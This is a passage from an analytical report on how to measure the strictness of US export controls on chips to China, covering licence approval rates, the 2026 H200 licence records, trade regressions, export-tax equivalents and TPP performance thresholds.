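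The self-selection argument is also right. If exporters apply only for licences they expect to get, a high approval rate is compatible with both a strict policy and a lax one. McCaul therefore couldn't infer laxity from a denial rate of 8%, but BIS couldn't use the same data to show it was strict either. The claim that most licences were for harmless goods would, if true, settle more of the dispute, but outsiders can't check it without a breakdown by product.

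McCaul was also right, whatever the percentages, that officials chose to approve licences they could have refused, which left the companies free to buy up to the approved amounts. For some buyers, approval was the published policy. The restrictions on SMIC, for example, covered only technology below 10 nanometres, so it could go on buying equipment for older kinds of chip. Congress could reasonably object to that policy, but the approval rate was a poor measure of it.

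### The H200 licences of 2026

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published much better data on one product, AI chips. The law normally keeps licence applications confidential, but the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, used a power that allows their release when secrecy would harm the national interest. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000.

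The records cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026. BIS's summary, dated 11 May, lists 3,444,160 chips requested and 879,868 approved across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). On 19 December, four weeks before BIS formally changed its review policy, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists many of the approvals by buyer. The last row of the table is the remainder.

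| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| All other buyers, both makers | 307,868 | (included at left) |

The figure of 75,000 appears seven times, which suggests that officials capped how many chips each manufacturer could sell to each customer. If so, the approval rate depends heavily on how many chips companies requested. BIS approved 26% of the chips overall, and the 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent were 17% of the 445,000 in the December application. If Nvidia had requested only 75,000, its approval rate would have been 100% and Tencent could have bought the same number of chips.

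People drew opposite conclusions from the release. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said BIS had approved "about one out of every four" and wasn't approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny".

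BIS licensed 879,868 chips, about one in four of those requested, but neither figure alone shows how strict the policy is. The other 2.56 million weren't necessarily refused, since some applications may still have been pending on 11 May, and companies that expect officials to cut their requests have a reason to ask for too much. A better comparison is with the previous policy, a presumption of denial, under which BIS would have approved few or none of these sales. By that standard, the licences are a large loosening, whatever share of the requests they represent.

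Claims about who received the chips can confuse approvals with shipments. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, former US official Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies the Pentagon classes as Chinese military companies. He was evidently describing approvals, since those for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD add up to 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. BIS had marked the licences "Approved, not shipped". Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after they had been cleared to buy.

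A named buyer may not be the final user either. The committee said it suspected some companies in Nvidia's applications of being fronts for smuggling, and that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. It is unclear whether BIS approved sales involving the suspected fronts. If it did, the table of buyers would be an unreliable guide to who ended up with the chips.

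### From approval to delivery

Very few of the approved chips had reached China by the summer. Reuters reported in May that the Commerce Department had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the H200 but that Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The statement also covered Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

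Shipments then picked up, and Nvidia made its $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales between August and October before it stopped shipping the chips.

By then, the Chinese government was holding back many of the H200s in Hong Kong. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA, puts the stockpile there at about 600,000. It also cites reporting from July that Beijing might let companies import fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training AI models, and wanted them to run the models on Chinese processors. That limit would be less than a quarter of what BIS had approved by May.

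The estimate of 600,000 comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with the other figures. AMD's approvals in the table come to 300,000 chips, which leaves at most about 580,000 for Nvidia as of 11 May. BIS may have approved more since then, and Reuters reported in July that a subsidiary of the telecoms company ZTE was among the latest buyers cleared. But at $20,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $12 billion, while Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China from May to October came to less than $3.3 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, or there were far fewer than 600,000.

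The United States had licensed several times as many chips as Beijing was reportedly willing to let in, so Chinese policy was the tighter limit by the autumn. This is less certain for the first half of the year, when US procedures probably caused some of the delay. Nvidia says the licensing process took more than half a year, and the January rule required testing at a US laboratory.

The quantities at each stage measure different things:

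| Stage | Figure in the H200 case | What it measures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.44 million chips by May 2026 | What sellers hope to ship under the current policy | Padded requests, overlapping applications, firms that don't apply |
| Approved | 879,868 chips by May 2026 | The most that US officials will allow so far | Unused licences, conditions, later approvals or revocations |
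| Ordered and sold | $2.4bn of licensed Hopper chips, August to October 2026 | What customers buy, given both governments' rules | Cancelled orders, stockpiling, several products in one figure |
| Delivered | About 10,000 chips each for several companies by November 2026 | What buyers can use | Chips held at the border, resale, anonymous sources |

Approved quantities are the best evidence of how BIS applies a rule, because they reflect its own decisions. Delivered quantities are better for judging Chinese companies' access to computing power, but they also depend on demand and on decisions by Beijing and Nvidia. Deliveries in July were minimal, although BIS had already licensed hundreds of thousands of chips. The delivery figures therefore did not show how much BIS had approved, and estimating China's computing power from the approvals would have greatly overstated the gain.

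Orders reflect demand, but customers can place them before a licence exists and cancel them if it never arrives. Customers can also switch to products outside the licensing system. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. These cards are less powerful and comply with the export rules. H200 licence statistics would not include these orders, although the limits on the H200 may well have prompted them.

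### Delay as a form of strictness

An exporter can also lose a sale while waiting for a licence decision. If a chip sells for two years before a better one replaces it and a licence takes six months, the exporter loses a quarter of the selling time even if BIS approves every application. The customer may buy from a Chinese supplier in the meantime, and the licence may then be worth little when it arrives.

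Applications for China have long taken more time than others. In fiscal 2022 they averaged about 77 days, compared with about 40 days for all applications, according to testimony reported by Shepardson. The average for all applications rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, according to the BIS annual reports that Zheng cites. The number of applications processed fell over the same period.

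Zheng's own evidence is a survey that the US-China Business Council carried out in July 2026. Among its findings:

- 95% of companies named long review times as a problem, and 71% had experienced delays in getting licences for China.
- 66% had had applications pending for at least three months, although the law requires a decision within 90 days, and 31% had waited one to two years.
- 56% said that comparable licences had taken one to three months before the current administration.
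- 82% said their pending applications were for goods with comparable alternatives from suppliers outside the United States.
- 73% had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of delays, and 36% had lost at least tens of millions of dollars.

The council represents American companies that do business in China and want licences faster, so it has an interest in the result. Only 31 companies responded, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to do so. Some questions had even fewer answers. The percentages on lost sales and foreign alternatives all match whole numbers of companies out of 11, so "73%" may mean eight companies. The survey can't show how common delays are among exporters generally, or how much trade has been lost because of them.

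It is more useful as a description of what delay does, and BIS's averages support the claim that waits have grown. The averages may understate the waits. If BIS calculates them from completed applications, as is usual, an application that has been pending for 18 months doesn't count until officials decide it. The average would then rise when BIS clears its backlog, just as exporters' situation is improving.

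Pending applications don't lower the approval rate either. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications, approves 45, denies five and leaves 50 undecided. Its approval rate is 90%, the same as if it had approved 90 and denied 10, but half as many sales can go ahead. An index of how strictly officials apply the rules should include the number of open applications and how long they have been waiting, broken down by product. A single average would hide the contrast in 2026, when BIS was approving large numbers of H200s while other exporters complained of waiting a year or more for permission to sell goods that China could buy elsewhere.

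## Regression studies of trade before and after the controls

BIS's licensing records cover only the sales that exporters applied to make. To measure how much trade the controls stopped, including sales nobody attempted, economists have to estimate what exports would have been without the controls. Most use difference-in-differences, which bases the estimate on trade in products and countries that the controls did not cover.

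### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose a government starts requiring licences for some of its chip exports to China. The table gives invented figures for monthly exports before and after the rule.

| Exports ($m a month) | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled chips to China | 100 | 72 | 0.72 |
| Uncontrolled chips to China | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Controlled chips to other countries | 100 | 125 | 1.25 |
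| Uncontrolled chips to other countries | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

Total exports to China fell by 19%, and exports of controlled chips fell by 28%. But exports of uncontrolled chips also fell, by 10%, perhaps because Chinese factories needed fewer chips of every kind. Relative to uncontrolled chips, exports of controlled chips fell by 20% (0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80).

Sales of controlled chips also rose 25% in other countries, while sales of uncontrolled chips there were flat, so world demand for controlled chips was probably growing. If demand had grown as fast in China, exports of controlled chips to China would have been 100 × 0.90 × 1.25, or $112.5 million. Actual exports were 36% below that, which is the estimated effect of the control. The raw total gives an estimate about half as large because it mixes the control with a slump in China and leaves out the growth in world demand.

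A regression makes the same comparison for thousands of trade flows at once. Bonnet and colleagues use an equation of this form for US exports:

exports = exp(β × After × China × Controlled + A + B + C)

"After", "China" and "Controlled" each equal 1 or 0, so their product is 1 only for controlled goods going to China once the rule applies. A, B and C are fixed effects. A is a separate constant for each combination of product and destination, and absorbs lasting differences such as established supplier relationships. B is a constant for each product and month, and absorbs worldwide booms and production problems. C is a constant for each destination and month, and absorbs recessions and exchange-rate movements. β measures the remaining change in exports of controlled goods to China, and the percentage change is e^β − 1. A β of −0.243, for example, is a fall of 21.6%.

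### What the method assumes

The estimate is right only if, without the control, the gap between controlled and uncontrolled exports to China would have changed in the same way as the same gap in exports to other countries. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. It fails if something other than the control, such as a government campaign to build chip factories, changed Chinese demand for the controlled goods specifically. It also fails if buyers stock up before the rule, because the pre-control export figure is then too high.

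Researchers can test part of the assumption by estimating the gap for each month before the rule to see whether it was already changing. In their figures for other countries' exports, Bonnet and colleagues found no significant change in the ten months before the US rules. That makes an existing trend less likely, but it can't rule out the effect of a new Chinese policy that started at about the same time as the control.

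The control can also affect sales of the goods and countries used for comparison. In the example, suppose that $10 million of the extra $25 million sold in other countries was chips that would otherwise have gone to China. Without that diversion, sales elsewhere would have grown only 15%, and the estimated effect would be 30% instead of 36%. A product code that contains both controlled and uncontrolled chips causes the opposite error, because steady sales of the uncontrolled chips hide part of the loss.

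### Estimates that point in different directions

Four studies apply versions of this method to chip controls or the controls that preceded them. Deseatnicov and colleagues analyse US exports to 231 countries from January 2017 to December 2021. *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024) uses monthly exports from 36 countries to 190 destinations between January 2018 and September 2023, covering 672 machinery and electronics codes. *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* (Kim and Cho, 2024) uses South Korean exports from January 2018 to March 2024. Bonnet and colleagues cover seven exporters (counting the EU as one) and 32 product codes from January 2017 to August 2024.

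The table compares the three studies whose data run past October 2022. Hayakawa's percentages are conversions of the published coefficients.

| Exports to China | Hayakawa | Bonnet and colleagues | Kim and Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chips | −30% to −64%, depending on type | −22% or −36%, depending on method | – |
| US chipmaking equipment | −63% | No significant change | – |
| South Korean chips | −31% (memory) | No significant change | −14% (memory −32%) |
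| Taiwanese chips | No significant change (one code) | −26% | – |
| Japanese equipment | No significant change | +65% | – |
| Dutch or EU equipment | Netherlands: −61% before a rush in spring 2023 | EU: +139% | – |

"Significant" here means that chance alone would seldom produce an estimate so far from zero. The studies agree that US chip exports to China fell, but they disagree about almost everything else. Much of the disagreement arises because they cover different periods, use different product codes and choose different trade as a comparison.

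### US exports before the AI chip rules

Deseatnicov and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each of their six sets of controlled product codes. Five estimates were indistinguishable from zero, and the sixth was slightly positive. When they kept only groups of products with at least one controlled code, exports of controlled goods to China were significantly higher in four of the six sets.

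The study period largely explains the finding of no fall. The main new restrictions in those years were Entity List additions such as Huawei and SMIC, which limited purchases by the listed companies while other Chinese customers could go on buying.

Their main estimate also mostly reflects whether China buys relatively more or fewer controlled goods than other countries do, and is not a full before-and-after comparison. They left out a fixed effect for each product and destination because their sets of controlled codes barely changed, so it would have absorbed nearly all the variation they wanted to measure. But China may buy more of these goods because it has a huge electronics industry, regardless of licensing.

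When they added the missing fixed effect in a version with quarterly data, exports of controlled goods to China, relative to other trade, were higher between mid-2018 and early 2020 than at the start of 2017. They suggest that companies were shipping uncontrolled items early in case later rules restricted them.

Their regressions did detect the effect of tariffs. In one of the main estimates, each extra percentage point of Chinese tariff reduced US exports by about 2.9%. A tariff applies to everything under a product code, whereas an export control may cover only a few items in it. The regressions could therefore detect a barrier across a whole code, but the lack of an effect from export controls is weak evidence about the few items they covered.

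### US chips after October 2022

Processors are the largest group of US chip exports to China. Hayakawa estimates that their value fell by 64% after the October 2022 rule, compared with the period between Huawei's 2019 listing and the rule. The number of processors fell by 56%, and their average price didn't change significantly. Exports of memory, amplifiers and other chips fell by 30% to 35%.

The month-by-month estimate raises doubts about how much of the fall in exports the rule caused. It shows much larger quantities in 2019 and 2020 than after September 2022, but the fall from October 2022 onwards was mainly in prices, so much of the drop in quantity seems to have come before the rule. The long "before" period also includes the chip shortage of 2020 and 2021, when Chinese companies bought heavily.

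Bonnet and colleagues use the same US data to estimate the fall in exports in two ways. Their preferred method, which works in dollars and keeps months with no trade, gives a fall of 21.6%, while a method using the logarithm of exports gives 36%. The logarithmic method counts a 10% fall in a small product code as much as a 10% fall in a large one, so the gap suggests that exports fell proportionally more in the smaller codes.

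The logarithmic method also drops every month with no trade, because zero has no logarithm. A ban that stopped all exports under a code would therefore remove that code from the "after" data, and the average would cover only codes that still had trade. Hayakawa, and Kim and Cho, also use logarithms. The problem is probably small in these studies because trade under broad chip codes seldom falls to zero, but it would be serious in a study that could isolate the banned chips.

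Even the 21.6% estimate is imprecise. The standard error that Bonnet and colleagues report implies a 95% range from a fall of 39% to roughly no change. The range for the logarithmic estimate is 12% to 54%. This imprecision is unsurprising because the controlled US chip exports in the regression cover only 11 product codes and one destination.

Both studies may also attribute the effects of other measures to the October 2022 rule. BIS added more Chinese companies to the Entity List in October and December 2022, including the memory maker YMTC and the AI chip company Cambricon. Bonnet and colleagues deliberately exclude such listings from their list of controls, but lost sales to those companies still lower US exports to China under the same codes.

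The two studies also use different comparison groups. Hayakawa adds a fixed effect for each importer, product and month, so the estimate compares US processor sales to China with other countries' processor sales to China. This removes the effect of changes in Chinese demand for processors, the most obvious threat to the estimate, but it exaggerates the US loss when Chinese buyers switch suppliers. If US sales fall from $100 million to $80 million while other countries' sales rise from $100 million to $120 million, US sales have fallen by 20%, but they have fallen by a third relative to other countries' sales.

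### Chipmaking equipment and early buying

The studies' results differ most for chipmaking equipment. Hayakawa estimates that US exports of this equipment to China fell by 63% after October 2022, while Bonnet and colleagues find no significant change.

Supplier switching could explain part of the gap, since Bonnet and colleagues estimate that other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66%. If US sales had stayed level while everyone else's rose by that much, a comparison of suppliers would show US exports 40% lower. But Hayakawa also ran a version with separate effects for Japan and the Netherlands, two of the main alternative suppliers, and the estimate for the United States barely changed.

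The difference in the periods the studies cover probably matters more. Hayakawa's data end in September 2023. US equipment exports dipped after the October 2022 rule and recovered somewhat from the second half of 2023, so the longer study includes much more of the recovery. The period before the rule was also unusual, with a high starting point that makes the later drop look larger. After the US added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, the average price of US machines sold to China fell by 44% and their number rose by 88%. Hayakawa suggests that Chinese companies may have been buying simpler machines in case of further restrictions.

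The studies also cover different product codes. Hayakawa studies one code for chipmaking machines, while Bonnet and colleagues cover a wider range that includes vacuum pumps, fans and filters. Their comparison group includes the codes in that range that the US rules didn't affect, so they partly measure whether sales of chipmaking machines grew faster than sales of fans.

The Dutch figures show how much buying ahead of controls can change a result. In Hayakawa's basic estimate, Dutch equipment exports to China didn't change significantly after October 2022. Japan published a draft of its controls on 31 March 2023, and the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect that summer. When Hayakawa estimated the months from April 2023 separately, exports had fallen by 61% between October and March and then almost quadrupled. The basic estimate found no significant change because it averaged the two periods.

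Bonnet and colleagues' estimate of a 139% rise for the EU covers 23 months after October 2022, 17 of them after the buying rush began. Part of the difference from Hayakawa therefore comes from the months each study covers. Bonnet and colleagues also found that other countries' equipment sales rose only slightly at first, with the large increase coming about eight months after a US rule. Eight months after October 2022 is June 2023, in the middle of the rush. The delay fits Chinese companies hurrying to buy before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect at least as well as it fits a slow search for replacements for American machines.

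Bonnet and colleagues estimate an effect of 28% for the October 2022 US rule and 74% for the November 2023 rule. They attribute the larger effect partly to wider and stricter US controls and partly to fear of further controls. They describe the November 2023 rule as including about 140 additions to the Entity List, but BIS made those additions in December 2024, after their data end. The mistake shouldn't affect the estimates, which exclude Entity List measures, but the additions cannot explain why the second effect is larger.

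### Chinese industrial policy

Chinese companies would probably have bought more equipment even without US controls. The government's main chip investment fund allocated about $20 billion in its first phase and $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019, mostly to expand manufacturing. China's total equipment imports nearly doubled in the year to December 2023.

Difference-in-differences removes growth that affects everything China buys, but it can't remove a boom confined to chipmaking machines. Such a boom would raise sales of the products on the control list and look like an effect of the controls. Bonnet and colleagues partly address this by letting Chinese demand for each broad product group vary by month, which lowers the estimated increase in other countries' equipment exports from 66% to 37%. They can't do the same for individual product codes because each controlled code became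 controlled for all exporters to China at the same time, leaving no uncontrolled exports of that code to China for comparison.

The 37% figure is a better guide than the 66% figure to how much buying shifted towards other suppliers, although it probably still includes some of the investment boom. Exports from the EU, Singapore (94%) and Japan increased the most. Exports from South Korea and Malaysia didn't change significantly, and Taiwan's fell by 38%.

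Some of the trade may have gone through neighbouring countries. The same exporters' sales of equipment to Southeast Asia rose by 21% or 36%, depending on whether the regression includes exports to China. Bonnet and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove evasion, since they didn't track where the equipment went next. Factories moving out of China would also raise Southeast Asian imports.

In judging how much the US rules constrain buyers, what the extra machines can do matters more than where they came from. If Chinese chipmakers replaced American machines with equally good Japanese ones, the controls did them little harm. If they bought older machines because nobody would sell them the best ones, or bought early what they would have needed in 2025, the controls may have done them a great deal of harm. Any of these could produce the same rise in the dollar value of imports.

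### Chips from South Korea and Taiwan

The results of Hayakawa and of Kim and Cho are most similar for Korea's memory chips, its main chip export to China. After October 2022, these exports fell by 31% in one study and 32% in the other. Both found that the average price dropped while the number of chips didn't change significantly. Kim and Cho estimate that the price fell by 35% and conclude that Korean companies had shifted to cheaper, less advanced chips.

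A shift toward cheaper chips would be a composition effect, but the price data can't distinguish it from lower prices for the same chips. World memory prices collapsed in 2022. The regressions remove the part of the collapse that affected every destination equally, so lower prices can explain the remaining fall only if Chinese buyers got bigger discounts than others. The October 2022 rule defined controlled chips mainly by computing speed, a measure that doesn't apply to ordinary memory chips. Most of the fall in Korean memory exports must therefore have been an indirect effect, such as Chinese companies building fewer advanced servers, or unrelated to the rule.

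The two studies reach opposite results on an earlier measure, the August 2020 extension of US jurisdiction to more foreign-made chips bound for Huawei. Hayakawa estimates that Korean memory exports to China then fell by 39%, while Kim and Cho's figures imply a rise of 33%. Kim and Cho compare Korean sales to China with Korean sales elsewhere. Hayakawa also compares them with other countries' memory sales to China. Both results could be right if China was buying more memory from all its suppliers and Korea's competitors gained most of the increase.

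Kim and Cho overstate their smaller estimates. They report falls of 26% for discrete devices (single-function components) and 43% for their parts, but these are the raw coefficients, −0.258 and −0.427, read as percentages. Converting them the way Kim and Cho correctly convert their headline coefficients gives falls of 23% and 35%.

They also tested whether more precise matching changes the results by repeating the analysis without using control codes to pick out the affected products. The estimated fall in memory exports became smaller, as one would expect if uncontrolled goods were diluting the effect, but the estimate for all chips became larger. The precise matching also didn't cover the chips at the centre of US policy. The Korean government's matching table had no entry for 3A090 or 4A090, the control codes for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, so they had to infer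 the product codes from related controls.

Hayakawa found no significant change in Taiwan's exports of the main category of chips to China, while Bonnet and colleagues report a 26% fall across 11 chip codes and a longer period. Neither result is very informative about AI chips, because both estimates leave out the trade codes for computers, under which most AI chips are shipped.

Hayakawa separately examined the trade code for computer parts, which includes Nvidia's boards. Taiwan's exports to China under this code rose by 26% in value and 40% in quantity after the US restricted Nvidia's best chips in late August 2022. Hayakawa attributes the increase to Nvidia's slowed-down A800 and H800 chips. The estimate ends in September 2023, shortly before the US restricted those chips too, so it is a fair measure of how little the first rule constrained Chinese buyers but does not cover the later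 rules.

### Broken links between companies

Trade under a product code can stay level while individual buyers lose their suppliers. Hayakawa found no significant change in US processor exports to China after the US put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. One explanation is that phone makers such as Xiaomi and Apple bought more as Huawei bought less. A regression on product codes would then show no effect from the listing, even if Huawei had lost every American supplier.

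Crosignani, Han and colleagues found in *Securing technological leadership?* (2026), which Bonnet and colleagues summarise, that US companies were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers once those customers came under export controls. The Chinese companies then rearranged their supply chains, and the American suppliers' profitability, market value and employment fell.

Data on supplier relationships, unlike customs data, show whether a rule changed what the targeted company could buy from a particular seller. But they don't measure the loss to the buyer, because they record the end of the relationship in the same way whether the company replaced its American supplier with an equally good Japanese one or couldn't replace it at all. The losses of American suppliers measure the policy's cost to the exporting country, and they depend on whether the suppliers could find other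 customers as well as on how strict the control was.

A count of broken links can also miss a severe control. If a supplier still sells a customer ordinary parts after a ban on its best chips, their link doesn't count as broken. The ideal data would record the products each supplier sold to each customer before and after the control.

### Converting the estimates into an export tax

Bonnet and colleagues convert their results into export-tax equivalents by dividing the percentage fall in exports by an elasticity, as economists do when converting other trade barriers into tariffs. Their main elasticity is 5, a common value for manufactured goods, and they also calculate results for 3 and 7.

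| Estimated fall in US chip exports to China | Elasticity 3 | Elasticity 5 | Elasticity 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6% (preferred method) | 7.2% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| 36.1% (logarithms) | 12.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% |

They emphasise a range of 4% to 7%, which they call a "moderate but meaningful trade friction". By the same method, the rise in other countries' equipment exports is equivalent to an export subsidy of between 4.5% and 13.2%. The subsidy figure only expresses the size of the increase, which came from higher Chinese demand, not lower prices.

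The tax equivalent depends as much on the elasticity as on the trade estimate. Buyers usually respond less to higher costs in the first year or two than later, so the elasticity is lower at first and the tax equivalent is higher. At an elasticity of 2, the two estimated falls would be equivalent to taxes of 11% and 18%. Bonnet and colleagues also note that advanced chips have few substitutes, which points to a low elasticity and a higher tax equivalent for those chips.

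Simple division understates the tax when trade falls steeply, as their estimates for Russia show. Chip exports to Russia from the six exporters other than the United States fell by 93%, although Western sanctions after the 2022 invasion overlapped with the export controls. Division would equate this near-embargo with a tax of less than 19%.

With a constant elasticity, the formula is:

tax equivalent = (1 − fall in exports)^(−1/elasticity) − 1

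At an elasticity of 5, it gives a tax of about 70% for the Russian figure. For US chip exports to China, it gives taxes of 5.0% and 9.4% instead of 4.3% and 7.2%.

### Testing the equivalent on a known ban

An export-tax equivalent estimated for a whole product code can hide a ban on some of the products in it. Suppose a code has $100 million of monthly exports to China, and a rule bans the AI chips that make up a fifth of them. If nothing else changes and the elasticity is 4, exports under the code fall by 20%, which the constant-elasticity formula converts to a tax of 5.7% (simple division gives 5%). That figure doesn't describe the barrier on any of the chips, since it is prohibitive for the banned ones and zero for the rest.

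The table varies the case. The last row is an actual tax on every chip under the code.

| Policy and response | Fall in exports under the code | Export-tax equivalent | Barrier on the AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the 20% that are AI chips | 20% | 5.7% | Prohibitive |
| Same ban, and half the lost spending moves to permitted chips under the same code | 10% | 2.7% | Prohibitive |
| Same ban, after buyers stocked up on six months' extra supply in the year before | 27% | 8.3% | Prohibitive |
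| Same ban, but AI chips were half of the code's trade | 50% | 18.9% | Prohibitive |
| 5.7% tax on every chip under the code | 20% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The equivalent ranges from 2.7% to 18.9% even though the barrier on AI chips is the same in the first four rows. It depends mainly on how much of the code's trade the ban covered and how buyers reacted. Stockpiling makes the control look stricter because it raises the average for the year before the ban to $110 million a month. Substitution within the code makes the control look looser, which can reflect a real benefit to buyers if the permitted chips are good enough. If buyers spent more in total on slower chips, the equivalent would turn negative, and the ban would look like a subsidy.

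The first and last rows are indistinguishable in customs data, but they would affect a company trying to train a large AI model very differently. The company could pay a 5.7% tax and get the chips it wanted, but under the ban it couldn't buy them legally at any price.

The estimated 21.6% fall in US chip exports to China is ambiguous in the same way. It could reflect a small obstacle to every sale, a complete ban on about a fifth of them, or some combination of the two. Neither extreme is likely, since the rules covered a narrow set of chips and TSMC makes the most important of them in Taiwan. A good part of the fall probably came from company listings, caution among exporters and weaker Chinese demand for American chips.

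Export-tax equivalents are more informative when a control applies fairly evenly to everything under a product code. If every shipment needs a licence that officials eventually grant, for example, the paperwork and delay act much like a tax on the whole trade. The estimates can also show how much a control has disrupted a country's chip trade as a whole, which may be what a trade ministry wants to know. They are a poor measure of how hard it is to get banned products when the ban covers only a few.

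## Indicators taken from the rules: performance thresholds, coverage and counts

Trade regressions mix banned chips with permitted ones, but the regulations specify which chips need a licence, so an analyst can measure some aspects of stringency from the legal text alone. The usual indicators are the speed a chip can reach before it needs a licence, the share of products a rule covers, and the number of rules or company listings that BIS has issued. They are available as soon as BIS publishes a rule, and neither stockpiling nor weak Chinese demand can distort them. But they mostly measure coverage, and provide little information about how officials apply the rules or what alternatives buyers have.

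### Calculating a chip's TPP

TPP is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions a second, times the number of bits in each operation. Datasheets usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP is usually the datasheet speed times the number of bits. A chip reaches the limit of 4,800 at a datasheet speed of 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit operations.

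Two details of the definition of total processing performance (TPP) can change a chip's TPP a lot. If a chip handles several number formats, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the one that gives the highest TPP. The Bureau also counts only "dense" calculations, in which the chip processes every number. Manufacturers often advertise a higher "sparse" speed, which a chip reaches only when at least half the numbers are zeros that it can skip.

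The H200 datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. The dense speed is half of that, and multiplying it by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's. An analyst who used the speed with sparsity would get 31,664 and wrongly conclude that the H200 exceeded the TPP limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review.

Nvidia's top chip in late 2026 is the Rubin GPU. Nvidia lists dense speeds of 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, both of which give a TPP of 140,000. The 16-bit speed is only 4,000 trillion operations a second, which would give a TPP of 64,000.

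Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300, Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025, has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200 and 23.6 times that of the H20. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, so the B300's is about 56,000 and the H20's about 2,370.

### What the limits allow

The performance limit in the October 2022 rule was equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, according to the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. A chip also had to reach the interconnect limit to be covered, so one with a slow enough interconnect was not covered, whatever its TPP.

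The October 2023 rule replaced the interconnect test with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. The table shows how the two limits combined for data-centre chips going to China.

| TPP | Can ship without a licence or notice | Can ship if BIS doesn't object to a notice | Needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
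| 1,600 to 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | Density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Density of 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | Density from 1.6 to 5.92 | Density of 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

In the middle column, the exporter had to notify BIS before the first shipment, and BIS and other agencies had 25 days to object.

A chip with a TPP above 2,400 and a density below 1.6 would need at least 1,500 square millimetres of logic, more than fits on a single piece of silicon. The practical ceiling for freely exportable data-centre chips was therefore a TPP of about 2,400, and the H20 is just below it at about 2,370. To stay under the density limit of 3.2, the H20 also needs at least 740 square millimetres of logic, which it has because all of Nvidia's Hopper chips use the same large design. The H20 is the same size as an H100 but has about 15% of its TPP.

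When a manufacturer takes the trouble to stay slightly under a limit, the limit is almost certainly preventing it from selling something faster. This is evidence that the rule binds, and it doesn't require sales figures.

The January 2026 rule left these limits in place but changed how officials treat applications for chips above them. The change applied only to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia couldn't design a new chip for China with a TPP of 20,900. The H200's TPP is therefore a better guide than the rule's 21,000 ceiling to what Chinese buyers could hope to get.

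### A fixed limit gets stricter

The most common measure of a limit's stringency compares the limit with the fastest chip available without controls, often called the frontier. The table makes this comparison for two chips and two limits.

| Chip or limit | TPP | Share of H100 (2022) | Share of B300 (2025) | Share of Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | About 2,370 | 15% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Limit above which a data-centre chip always needs a licence | 4,800 | 30% | 8.6% | 3.4% |
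| H200 | 15,832 | 100% | 28% | 11% |
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 133% | 37% | 15% |

The 4,800 threshold has not changed since October 2022, but in four years it went from 30% of the frontier to 3.4%. BIS would have had to raise it to about 42,000 to keep it at 30%.

The speed of this automatic tightening depends on how fast chips improve. If frontier performance doubles every d years, a fixed limit that starts at a share s of the frontier will be at this share after t years:

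s × 2^(−t/d)

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the dense 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, so a fixed limit falls by about 38% a year relative to their performance. A limit that started at 30% of their performance would fall to 4.4% in four years. The actual fall was somewhat faster, partly because Rubin's advantage is greatest at 4 and 8 bits. At 16 bits, the H200 has a quarter of Rubin's performance rather than a ninth.

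A fixed limit becomes stricter over time only in comparison with what Chinese buyers could have bought without the control, because they have not lost access to any chip. That is the right comparison for measuring stringency, since many of them would have moved on to Blackwell and Rubin chips along with everyone else.

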